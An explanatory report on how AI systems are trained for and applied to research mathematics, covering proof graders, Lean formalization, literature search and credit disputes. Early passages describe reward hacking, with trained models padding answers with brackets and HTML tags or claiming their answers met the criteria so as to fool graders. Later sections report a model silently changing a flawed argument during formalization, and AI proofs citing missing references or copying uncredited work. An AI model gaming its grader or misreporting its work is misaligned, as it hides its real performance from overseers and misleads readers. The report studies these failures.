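To close the loophole, they trained another model to check whether the faults the grader reported were real and justified its score. When they added this check to the grader's reward, the average quality of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate. The quality figures came from the checking model, so they aren't fully independent.

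The grader then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. That model also had to assess its own work, and 24% of its reward depended on this assessment, so admitting an error earned a higher reward than hiding it. Besides its gold-level IMO result, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam using a lot of computation. The best human score was 90.

Other experiments show how a model can fool its grader. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small language model graded answers to school word problems. The model being trained learned to add unnecessary brackets and HTML tags, and its grades kept rising after its real accuracy had peaked. The grader had the correct answers, so this was a very basic failure, and a stronger grader would be harder to fool.

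In *OPD Before RL* (2026), which used general tasks instead of proofs, models learned to state that their responses were correct or met the grading criteria. When the responses were regraded, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. At one stage of training, 41% of the groups of eight responses had received full marks for every response, so the model could no longer learn from the grades which responses in those groups were better.

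Grader mistakes do more damage on hard problems. Suppose a grader accepts every correct proof and one wrong proof in 100. If half of a model's attempts are correct, 99% of the accepted proofs are correct. If only one attempt in 1,000 is correct, about 91% of the accepted proofs are wrong, and training reinforces them. GRPO reinforces them strongly, because the only accepted attempt in a group gets a large advantage.

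Errors in research proofs can also be very hard to find. Liu reports that twelve rounds of review with three leading AI systems found nothing wrong in a number theory manuscript, but the checking agent OSVerify then found an error. Careful refereeing is also slow, and *QED-Nano* (2026) notes that training needs graders that are quick as well as accurate.

### Making problems of the right difficulty

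In *The Two-Hump Problem*, Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues (2026) measured how few research problems are hard but solvable. They studied the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, an open question from 1965. It concerns pairs of words, called presentations, written in the letters x and y and their inverses. The two words act as rules for simplifying other words, and the conjecture covers the pairs whose rules reduce every word to nothing. It says that a few kinds of move can always turn such a pair into plain x and y. A program can easily check a finished sequence of moves, but there is no reliable sign of progress, because the words may have to get longer before they get shorter.

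On a standard set of 1,190 presentations, an improved search solved 604 when limited to examining 10,000 positions for each. With a limit of 1 million, it solved only 36 more, and with a limit of 10 million it solved no others, leaving 550 unsolved. Most of the problems in this set would be either too easy or impossible for a model training on it.

Scrambling the solved state like a Rubik's cube produced only easy problems. Fagan and colleagues made harder ones by systematically substituting new expressions for x and y in presentations they could already solve. The new presentations are always solvable, but their short solutions often pass through longer words, which makes those solutions hard to find. This method and a game in which one program sets problems for another produced more than 1.1 million hard, solvable presentations.

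Training on the generated problems improved the agents, and the team solved over 100 presentations from the standard set that nobody had solved before. But the improved search alone can solve all 640 solved presentations, so the new solutions are better evidence for the search's larger, better-chosen moves than for the generated problems.

Developers can also make a hard problem easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the beginning of a known solution and adjusts how much it shows until the model succeeds about half the time. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) splits a hard problem into two or three easier ones that teach the necessary skills, then tests whether seeing their solutions helps a model solve the original. Both methods start from a known solution to the hard problem, so developers can't apply them directly to an open one.

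### Learning while working on a problem

To solve a hard problem at the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof generated variations of it, including easier ones, and trained on any proofs it found until it could solve the original. The variations gave it problems of graded difficulty to train on instead of a single hard problem.

It solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including that year's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. It didn't solve either combinatorics problem. Google DeepMind didn't say how much of its success came from this extra training.

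Liu thinks a research system must learn in this way, since its training data can't include solutions to open problems. As a substitute, his own agent, Rethlas, leaves the model unchanged but keeps notes on examples, failed approaches and referees' reports, and consults them in later attempts. In a 2026 comparison on a question about polynomials in combinatorics, GPT-5.6 Sol at its strongest setting gave an incomplete answer, while Rethlas, using the same model, found a counterexample in just under five hours. The comparison covers only one problem, and Rethlas differs from the plain model in other ways, including an independent checker.

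### What the laboratories have disclosed

DeepSeekMath-V2, Seed-Prover 1.5 and *Aristotle* (2025) describe the training data and rewards for their systems. Aristotle formalized GPT-5.2 Pro's Erdős proofs. Its developers automatically translated a large collection of statements into Lean and trained it on the proofs that its search found, leaving out trivial ones.

It is much less clear how the general-purpose models behind the most famous results of 2026 were trained. Liu's history of those results doesn't cover what OpenAI and Anthropic trained the models on. The Beam report gives more detail about its sources, which included expert-level mathematics problems as well as the rewritten forum questions. Beam's developers generated these problems by having one model combine concepts and others look for errors, ambiguities and shortcuts. The larger laboratories may do something similar, but the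 Beam report isn't evidence that they do.

Disclosure can also come late. Google DeepMind published AlphaProof's full method in November 2025, sixteen months after the contest.

### Did developers end the shortage, or did the skill transfer?

Developers might have found enough research-level material to train on, or models might have learned to reason from checkable tasks and then applied that skill to research. Aggarwal and colleagues found that training on one kind of answer improved scores on others, which shows that such skills can transfer. However, all their tests had checkable answers.

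Son and colleagues' experiment suggests that research material has some value of its own for training. Two teacher models wrote 220,000 attempts at the collected problems, and other models were trained to imitate these attempts. Two stronger models judged only about 4% of a sample of the attempts to be correct. Training on the attempts still raised scores on graduate- and research-level tests by 2.1 points, while training on two existing datasets with mostly correct solutions changed them by 0.0 and −0.5. Adding the research attempts to one of those datasets also raised olympiad scores by 2.0 points. These gains are small, and the models were well below the frontier and trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

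The unit distance disproof is probably a case of transfer, at least in part. OpenAI described its model as a general-purpose reasoner, and days later Anthropic reported that its own model, Claude Mythos, had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. It is more likely that both models had learned to reason well with published mathematics than that both companies happened to have the same unusual training data. But Anthropic's result is weaker evidence than OpenAI's, because the conjecture was already known to be false by then. Either company may also have a large private collection of research problems, in which case transfer and unusual training data would each explain part of the result.

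Models can solve open problems even if the shortage continues, because a model can solve a problem it succeeds on too rarely to learn from efficiently. At one success in 1,000 attempts, 98.4% of training groups of 16 attempts contain no success and are useless for training, but 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one proof. If Lean can identify that proof, the problem is solved, and the developer also has a new research-level proof to train the next model on.

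## How much of research mathematics can Lean's library express?

Lean can check a proof only after someone has stated the theorem in Lean, which requires a formal definition of every object the theorem mentions. Lean's library, Mathlib, already has the definitions needed for nearly all olympiad problems. A research theorem may involve objects that depend on dozens of other definitions, and someone has to write any that Mathlib lacks before the theorem can be stated.

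### The definitions beneath a modular form

Modular forms, which are central to number theory, show how these layers build up. In the simplest case, a modular form of weight k is a function f on the upper half of the complex plane. It must be differentiable in the complex sense, stay bounded as the imaginary part of z grows, and satisfy

f((az + b)/(cz + d)) = (cz + d)^k · f(z)

for all integers a, b, c and d with ad − bc = 1.

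Writing this in Lean requires complex numbers, limits, complex derivatives, and the group of 2 × 2 integer matrices that moves points around the half-plane. Mathlib has all of these, as well as modular forms. It defines complex numbers as pairs of real numbers and builds the real numbers from sequences of fractions.

A proof may need far more definitions than the statement of its theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line of Lean: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. Its proof also needs definitions of elliptic curves, which are a type of curve with a cubic equation, and of modular forms. A solution to Fermat's equation would give an elliptic curve, and that curve would correspond to a modular form of a kind that doesn't exist.

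The proof uses the Jacobian of a curve, a higher-dimensional object that mathematicians often treat as a scheme. A scheme is a space glued from pieces that each come from a ring, a system with addition and multiplication. Defining a scheme requires rings, their prime ideals, a topology on those ideals, and a consistent way to assign functions to each region.

The sunny-lines problem from the 2025 IMO, by contrast, mentions only whole numbers, points and lines. The experts who translated the 2024 problems for Google DeepMind's systems had to be careful, but they didn't have to formalize a theory first.

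### What Mathlib covers

Anthropic says its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is more than five times as long as Mathlib, which implies that Mathlib has fewer than 2.6 million lines of code. Liu says the library covers much of the undergraduate curriculum and a substantial amount of graduate material. Its coverage is good in algebra, topology and the foundations of analysis, and thinner in differential geometry, partial differential equations and more advanced number theory.

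Recent projects show some of what Lean's library lacked. Anthropic's agents had to develop Jacobians as schemes. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, September 2026) built eight infinite families of finite simple groups and 15 of the 26 exceptional ones, called sporadic groups. Group theorists have known these standard objects for decades.

The gaps in Mathlib also affect what formal tests measure. Problems submitted to Lean's leaderboard for AI formalization should be ones that users can state mostly with existing Mathlib definitions, "perhaps with a page or so of additional setup". *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a MathArena set of 41 Lean statements based on papers from March and April 2026, so Lean can express some current research. But people who write such tests naturally choose theorems that are practical to state. The problems in FrontierMath Erdős are also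 convenient to state, since they mostly concern whole numbers, graphs and points. A high score on these tests would be weak evidence of ability in a field whose basic objects aren't in the library.

### Why a missing definition costs more than a missing proof

A Lean user who can't yet prove a statement can write "sorry" in place of the proof, and other people can still build on the statement. But a missing definition delays every statement that mentions the object.

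*Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification of finite simple groups in Lean without proving it. Groups describe symmetry, and the simple ones don't break down into smaller factors, much like prime numbers. The classification lists all the finite simple groups. Van Doorn skipped every proof by adding an axiom called "omitted", which makes Lean accept any statement as true, but he still had to define the groups on the list.

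He defined some of the sporadic groups by presentations, which are lists of generators and the equations they satisfy. A presentation may take only a few lines, but it can be hard to prove even how many elements the group has. A contributor to a discussion in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2024) likewise said that defining the sporadic groups should be easy, and proving anything about the definitions much harder. Höhn instead built his groups from codes, lattices and geometries, and proved their sizes and that they are simple. His versions are much more useful for proving further theorems.

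A bad definition is also harder to notice and fix than a bad proof. Lean rejects an invalid proof but accepts any definition that makes formal sense. Correcting a definition can break every later proof that depends on it, while replacing a proof leaves the theorem unchanged.

### Correct Lean with the wrong meaning

Suppose someone wants to prove that every modular form of weight 12 has a certain property, but types 11 instead. Taking a = d = −1 and b = c = 0 in the equation above gives f(z) = (−1)^11 · f(z), so f(z) must be 0 everywhere. The only modular form of weight 11 is the zero function, so the statement may be trivial to prove. Lean would accept the proof because it checks only the statement as typed.

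One safeguard is to agree on the statement before anyone tries to prove it. A program called a comparator can then confirm that a finished proof proves exactly that statement. Anthropic used one to check its version of Fermat's Last Theorem against Mathlib's. Jason Rute, writing in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), thought it would be good to agree on statements for many open problems, but warned that these could be wrong too. Someone still has to read the statement and every definition it uses, which takes minutes for Fermat's Last Theorem and much longer for a theorem about schemes.

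### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid change over time:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here ν is the viscosity and f is an external force. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that it can. In OpenAI's solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without bound in a finite time while its energy stays finite. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines.

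There were two questions about what this established. The first was whether OpenAI had solved the problem people had in mind. The official problem asks for a proof of any one of four statements. A and B say that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in infinite space (A) or in a repeating box (B). C and D say that some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown.

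OpenAI proved C and D. Neither contradicts A or B, because a fluid might break down only when an outside force acts on it. Liu is therefore right that OpenAI didn't solve the problem without a force, but OpenAI's claim to have met the official terms is also correct. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a proof of breakdown without a force, along with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. They hadn't released the numerical part of the proof when Liu wrote his notes.

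The second question was whether the Lean proof vouches for the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they differ. One lemma in the paper concerns an operator N, which differentiates a function in a fixed direction, and its inverse N⁻¹. If ‖F‖_m is the largest size that F and its derivatives up to order m can reach, the two versions are:

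- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖_m ≤ C · ‖F‖_(m+4)
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖_m ≤ K · ‖F‖_(m+5)

The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of F. Both proofs split F into waves and add up their contributions. The contributions shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency in the paper's proof, which is just enough for a finite total in two dimensions, and like the inverse fourth power in the Lean proof.

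The other example is a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper relies on a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof uses an easier version of that theorem, makes up the difference with another inequality, and ends with a different bound. Bastounis and colleagues don't say why the agents took a different approach, but it may be because Mathlib had no ready-made version of the published theorem.

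A simpler experiment shows how this can happen. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for a Lean version of the argument. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model corrected the mistake without pointing it out and returned a valid proof. When the only goal is Lean code that compiles, a system doesn't need to preserve an error, or even a correct argument if another one is easier to formalise.

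Liu writes that people disputed whether OpenAI's formal statement captures the informal one. The examples from Bastounis and colleagues concern lemmas and arguments inside the proof. They accept that Lean shows the main theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. So the mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a fluid can break down, but it does to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma with four derivatives, because Lean has checked only the version with five.

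Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their argument concerns the worst case, so it gives little indication of how often a careful translator would fail on a real paper.

### What formalization used to cost, and what it costs now

Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, quotes a 2005 article by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, who estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week. At that rate, one person would need about 300 years to formalize the 15,000 pages of the classification of finite simple groups. Research papers also leave out many more steps than textbooks do.

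The Liquid Tensor Experiment is a good baseline for what people could do with Lean. In December 2020, Peter Scholze asked for a formal proof of a difficult theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved about liquid vector spaces. A team led by Johan Commelin finished it in July 2022, about 19 months later. It had to formalize the definitions of a very new theory, as well as a lot of standard algebra that Mathlib lacked.

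In 2016, Maryna Viazovska used modular forms to find the densest packing of equal spheres in eight dimensions. In March 2024, she and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to formalize the proof, and Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., completed the final stages in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that dozens of Claude agents formalized the theorem in 11 days in August 2026, proving 29,511 theorems and generating about six billion output tokens. People set some priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents built on earlier human work, including Mathlib and 106 files adapted from two other projects. Before working on a statement, they usually had other agents check that it was true, which caught several false ones early.

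*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger project, in which staff at Axiom Math and dozens of AI agents formalized the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. About 100 mathematicians had proved the classification in more than 500 articles. A contributor to the 2024 Zulip discussion had called formalizing it hopeless for people because of the proof's length, but thought AI might soon manage it because the proof needs much less machinery than that of Fermat's Last Theorem.

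The amount of code supports the point about machinery. The table also includes the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, which Axiom formalized in November.

| Source | Pages | Lines of Lean | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 | 13 million | About 100,000 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 15,000 | 43.1 million | About 2,900 |
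| Stacks Project | 7,500 | 16 million | About 2,100 |

Wiles's proof depends on decades of earlier work that its 129 pages only cite, and the agents had to formalize the parts they needed that weren't already in Mathlib. The classification papers and the Stacks Project contain far more of their own background, so the 35-fold difference between Wiles's proof and the classification doesn't mean the proof is 35 times as dense.

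Formalizing the classification also exposed errors. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) counts 34 major logical discrepancies in the published literature. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, single out a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. According to Huxiu, a claim in John Walter's 1986 proof fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to fill the gap with a new theorem, based on Solomon's work from 1976. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

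### Does the new material reach Mathlib?

So far, the largest AI formalizations are in repositories separate from Mathlib. The three in the table total about 72 million lines, nearly 28 times the size of Mathlib. Mathlib's maintainers review what goes into it, and people couldn't review that much code nearly as fast as agents write it.

Much of the code isn't suitable for a general library anyway. Anthropic says its proof is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept". One likely obstacle is that the agents proved several deep theorems only in the special cases needed for Fermat's Last Theorem. At one point, Claude noticed that a lemma about a general class of elliptic curves required a very hard theorem, but that there was a shortcut for the one curve in the proof. The shortcut doesn't help a mathematician interested in a different curve.

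The low reuse that Aryal measured in OpenAI's Lean proofs is probably another obstacle. Even among proofs that use no automated tactics (which make Lean search for routine steps), reuse achieved 55% of the possible shortening in OpenAI's proofs, compared with 86% in Mathlib. AI-written proofs can meet a library's standards when they improve on what is there. *From Solvers to Research* notes that the main library of Metamath, an older proof system, accepted 23 proofs from an early language model because they were shorter than the existing ones.

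Code can be reusable without being in Mathlib. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a library of definitions and theorems that people and AI agents can import directly, each linked to the original text. Kevin Buzzard, whose project at Imperial College London supplied some of the files that Claude adapted, told Anthropic that AI formalizations are "now robust enough to be built upon". His own project doesn't duplicate Claude's work. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* points out that Claude followed a 1995 account of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, while Buzzard is formalizing a more modern one.

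Separate libraries can define the same object in different ways, and a theorem about one version applies to the other only once someone proves that the two definitions agree. Höhn did this for several of his groups, which have more than one classical construction. Agents could probably do much of this work too, but each new large repository with its own definitions will add to it.

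## Can AI systems find and use results from the specialised literature?

Mathlib contains only a small part of known mathematics. Most of the rest is in journals, preprints and books, and a researcher may need to find one particular theorem among millions. Contestants hardly face this problem, because olympiad methods are few enough to learn in advance.

Using another mathematician's theorem requires finding it, checking that its hypotheses hold, and adapting it when they don't. For example, every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, endpoints included, has a largest value. This can fail without the endpoints, because f(x) = x gets as close to 1 as you like but never reaches it. Someone who cites the theorem for this function has found a relevant result but hasn't checked that it applies.

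### Open problems with published answers

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them, and "open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke had accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open", but Weil called them "unsolved" in a since-deleted post.

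The finds were still useful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists them and ten other problems for which GPT-5 found published partial results. Erdős scattered his problems across many sources and the solutions are often just as scattered, so mathematicians have wasted effort on questions that someone had already answered. Some solutions don't mention Erdős at all. Scientific American reports that Google's Gemini found the answer to problem 1089 in a 1981 paper, in an offhand remark made without realising that it solved the problem.

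*From Solvers to Research* reports that, of 13 problems from Aletheia's trial on 700 Erdős problems, eight had already been solved in the literature and five had seemingly new solutions.

Problem 397 misled people in a different way, because GPT-5.2 Pro wrote a proof instead of finding one. The problem asks whether an equation involving central binomial coefficients has infinitely many solutions. Aristotle formalized the proof in Lean, Terence Tao accepted it, and eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* called it a milestone. But the same question was Problem 3 on the first day of China's 2012 team-selection test, as Liu notes. The proof was still correct, but Lean can't check whether somebody has proved a theorem before. We also don't know whether the contest solution was in the model's training data.

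People now look for earlier solutions when an AI system appears to solve an open problem. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that nobody had found one for that problem, including KoishiChan, a contributor who had often found earlier solutions to other problems. Even carefully checked lists of open problems can still include solved ones. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) is a collection of open research problems whose status its developers checked with AI agents. It dropped a question about groups in October because the answer was already in print.

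### Searching by meaning

Ordinary search engines match words and usually return whole papers, but a mathematician often wants a single lemma, which may use different words and symbols from the search query. *Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine that compares the meanings of individual statements.

Each statement first has to be made readable on its own. A theorem in a paper might refer to "the space X in Definition 2.3", which means nothing out of context. A language model extracts each statement and records which earlier ones it depends on. The system then rewrites each statement to include whatever it needs from the earlier ones, starting with the definitions that depend on nothing else.

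Another model turns each rewritten statement into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that statements with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Matlas does the same to the user's query, q, and ranks each statement, s, by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (q · s) / (|q| |s|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. According to Liu, the collection has 8.51 million statements from about 435,000 papers in 180 journals and more than 1,900 textbooks.

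In *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026) had a model describe each theorem briefly in plain language, then searched the descriptions. On queries written by mathematicians, their tool found the right theorems and papers considerably more often than existing tools. Ju, Chen and colleagues don't report a comparable test of Matlas, but an early version of it helped Liu's agent Rethlas answer an open question.

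*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI system Rethlas answered a question D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. He asked whether every weakly quasi-complete ring of a certain kind is also quasi-complete, which is a stronger property. Rethlas found a counterexample in about 45 minutes. It first learned from the literature that it only needed a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete. A quotient is a simpler ring made by setting some elements to zero.

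Rethlas then searched Matlas for a theorem that such a ring exists. It didn't find one, but it found a paper on how rings relate to their completions, which are larger rings that include missing limits. That line of work led it to a theorem by Jensen, which gives conditions under which a ring is the completion of another ring with certain useful properties. Rethlas chose the ring of power series in x, y and z with x² = yz, checked that it met Jensen's conditions and built the counterexample from it. Ju, Gao and colleagues say that Jensen's theorem would be very hard to find without expertise in the field and doesn't look relevant at first.

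According to Liu, Rethlas blocks search in odd-numbered rounds and allows it in even ones, to balance thinking deeply against learning from the literature. An agent that reads how others approached a similar problem may be less likely to try something different.

Models also remember a lot of the literature from training. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that its system Ansatz passed all ten problems in First Proof's second batch without web search. It also states that a pass doesn't always mean a complete proof of the original problem.

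### How often do AI proofs misuse references?

In June 2026, the referees for First Proof's second batch found citation problems in at least 23 of the 39 AI submissions, according to Abouzaid and colleagues. At least 12 of these contained a reference that was wrong, didn't support the claim or didn't exist. The rest of these only left out work they should have cited.

Some of these errors ruined the proof. On Problem 3, GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness each relied on two lemmas that they credited to published papers, but the lemmas don't seem to be in those papers. Referees found a counterexample to one of the harness's lemmas. They also noted that a slightly weaker version of one of GPT-5.5 Pro's lemmas would amount to a form of an open conjecture.

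*QED* (2026) also found errors in a "high percentage" of citations in research-level proofs by GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Opus when no separate program checked the citations, but it gives no figure. By October, models were citing the literature substantially better, according to First Proof. ProofCouncil had adequate citations in seven of its ten solutions, compared with four for GPT-6 Astra on its own.

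A real theorem used where it doesn't apply is harder to catch. On Problem 2 of the second batch, the Princeton harness applied Richard Schwartz's theorem about paper Möbius bands, but the theorem only covers maps that preserve distances, and the maps in the problem don't preserve them.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight proofs that the older and weaker model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three First Proof problems. They matched 16 of its 22 citations to real papers and couldn't confirm that any of the other six were made up. But every proof relied on at least one important claim that the model hadn't justified. In one case it called a false statement "a fundamental result" and deduced the wrong answer from it. Their automatic check, which looked for phrases like this, found unjustified claims in only four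 proofs. In the other four, the model had mostly used real results in settings where they don't hold.

Eight proofs are too few to estimate a rate for current models, but they show why confirming that a reference exists isn't enough. Rethlas's checking agent also has to confirm that the cited theorem applies and that the proof and the cited paper define its terms the same way.

Rethlas must quote in full any theorem it cites. This rule is meant to prevent errors, but it led to one in a proof about algebraic groups. The proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, so Rethlas instead cited a survey of the book that it had found online. Liu found that the survey's version of the theorem left out the assertion the proof needed. The original theorem contains that assertion, so a person could fix the proof by changing the reference.

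### When the cited paper is wrong

A proof can quote a theorem accurately and satisfy all its hypotheses but still be unsound, because the theorem may be false. Ju and colleagues limited Matlas to journals and textbooks partly because they trust these more than preprints, but they acknowledge that peer review doesn't guarantee correctness.

If a theorem is true but its proof is wrong, as with the Unbalanced Group Theorem, someone can repair the proof and the results that rely on it still hold. Results that rely on a false theorem lose that support, although some may be true for other reasons. False theorems may be a particular danger to an agent that searches widely for anything to finish its proof, because they can make a hard problem look easy.

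One remedy is to prove the cited results again. After Rethlas answered Anderson's question, another agent, Archon, formalized the argument in Lean, together with key results from six of the papers it used. Ju and colleagues report that this took about 80 hours and 19,000 lines of code. People only had to download paywalled papers. The Lean proof doesn't depend on whether those six papers are correct, but this is a lot of work for a single counterexample.

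### Does wide reading give AI an advantage?

When a theorem doesn't apply, a mathematician may still be able to adapt its proof. This requires knowing which properties of the original objects the proof uses. The model in Gowers's test did this well when it improved Isaac Rajagopal's bound. Its sets contained much smaller numbers than Rajagopal's but closely matched them in four properties that matter to his proof, so most of the proof worked with few changes. The model built these sets using constructions dating from 1938 and 1963. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed at the same kind of task in two of the eight proofs by applying results from classical topology unchanged in a setting that needed new arguments.

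AI systems can read far more than people can. Someone who read a paper a day for 40 years would get through about 14,600, or 3% of the papers in Matlas. The unit distance disproof, which applied number theory to a question in geometry, is the best-known case of a model connecting distant fields. Castelvecchi (2026) reports that mathematicians also saw a surprising connection between subfields in an AI solution to Erdős problem 1196. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes a model that used the Kirszbraun extension theorem to get past an obstacle in computational geometry. The theorem comes from a distant part of mathematics and is about extending a map without stretching distances further.

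But systems also miss connections that specialists see. Problem 3 of First Proof's second batch asked for which probabilities an inequality about random sums always holds. The question is closely related to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which concerns how many groups of numbers from a list have a non-negative sum. GPT-5.5 Pro and the two harnesses built mainly on it all missed the connection. ProofCouncil's solution was correct and partly new, but the referees said that noticing the connection would have led it to a published theorem covering all probabilities up to 10^−46.

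AI systems can probably draw on more results than any individual can, but they don't reliably recognise a known problem in an unfamiliar form. We also hear more about the connections they find than the ones they miss.

### Uncredited and unpublished ideas

A system that has read so much can also use other people's ideas without crediting them. On Problem 2, ProofCouncil's solution followed parts of Schwartz's paper line by line. It reused his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and even his labels B, T, D and H, but didn't cite him. The UCLA harness used the same labels and cited two older papers on the subject but not his. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, found this "pretty shocking". Abouzaid and colleagues say that a person who submitted such a solution would have been accused of plagiarism.

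OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 drew more serious accusations. Howlett reported complaints about missing credit in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Liu adds that some researchers thought key ideas might have come from their unpublished work, and that people also disputed the credit for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September.

The claims about unpublished work are hard to test because outsiders can't see what OpenAI trained its models on. To reduce the risk of leaks, First Proof forbids its contributors to discuss their problems with any AI system beforehand unless the provider agrees to keep no data.

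One reply is that an AI system can arrive at the same ideas independently. In 2026 Ronnie Cheng let Liu's team try to prove the main results of a paper he had finished but not yet posted. Their system Danus proved them without access to the paper, and Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, describes its proof as equivalent to Cheng's. So a close match with unpublished work doesn't prove copying. However, Danus was given the exact statements to prove, and finding the right statements was part of Cheng's work.

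Another reply, from Gowers, is that mathematicians also build on one another's ideas. This answers the charge that such work isn't original, but it doesn't excuse leaving out citations. It can also be hard to tell how much a model has drawn on earlier work. For example, The Decoder reports that earlier proofs may have influenced GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of Erdős problem 281, although Tao called the model's proof "rather different". Weinreich worries that models will obscure their sources so often that readers can no longer trace ideas to the original papers.

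In September 2026, a group of leading mathematicians who advise AI companies published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, informed by more than 600 survey replies. The group restates the norm that authors should understand a paper's argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for its content. It also asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

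## How much do mathematicians know that is not written down?

Specialists use some facts and methods, usually called folklore, that no one has written down except perhaps in passing. Language models learn mainly from text, so even one that could find every published theorem may miss folklore and fail at research that depends on it.

Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) describes how little of what mathematicians understand is written down. Specialists in the same subfield can often explain the proof of a major theorem to each other in minutes, while a talk on it takes an hour and the 15- or 20-page paper takes hours or days to read. In conversation, people draw, gesture and ask questions, so they can spend the time on whatever the listener hasn't understood. When they write a paper, they translate their ideas into symbols and logic, which readers have to translate back.

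### How Thurston emptied a field

A foliation fills a space with layers that don't cross, like the pages of a closed book. In the 1970s Thurston quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, including an exact condition for a space to have one. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the subject because he was "cleaning it out".

Thurston believed that plenty of approachable questions about foliations remained, and he gave two reasons why mathematicians left the field. His papers assumed background that he had picked up from other people and didn't explain, so newcomers found the key proofs hard to learn. He had also assumed that people wanted answers, but they wanted to understand the subject themselves and get credit for their own theorems. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) points out that his 1976 paper, which supposedly killed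 the field, called for more work using older geometric methods, because the foliations his own method produced were hard to picture.

When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he mailed notes on his ways of thinking to about 1,200 people and was slow to publish proofs. That field flourished. Two cases can't show that his explanations made the difference, since the subjects differed too. The paper *As Thurston Says* also criticises the habit of drawing general conclusions about mathematical practice from quotations by famous mathematicians, whose opinions vary and change.

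Thurston thought that documents capture mathematicians' thinking rather poorly in geometric fields and much better in some algebraic ones. If he was right, and AI models know only what people have written, the models should do worse in geometry and topology than in algebra.

### Four kinds of unwritten knowledge

Some facts are standard among specialists but have no reference. As a student, Thurston was suspicious of results that everyone quoted and nobody seemed to have written down, but when he asked, people could explain them or send him to someone who could. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis gives an example from Garside theory, a branch of algebra that grew out of the study of braids. One of his theorems relied on more general versions of about a dozen classical papers. He could see that the old arguments would still work, but he never wrote out the hundreds of pages of details.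 A 700-page book by other people later supplied much of what was missing.

Mental pictures are harder to write down. Thurston observed that people take in visual information easily but are bad at drawing what they picture, so mathematicians have more and better figures in their heads than in their papers. He wrote that the Godbillon–Vey invariant, a quantity in foliation theory, measures the "helical wobble" of a foliation. He could evidently see this wobble, but the phrase remained mysterious to most of his readers.

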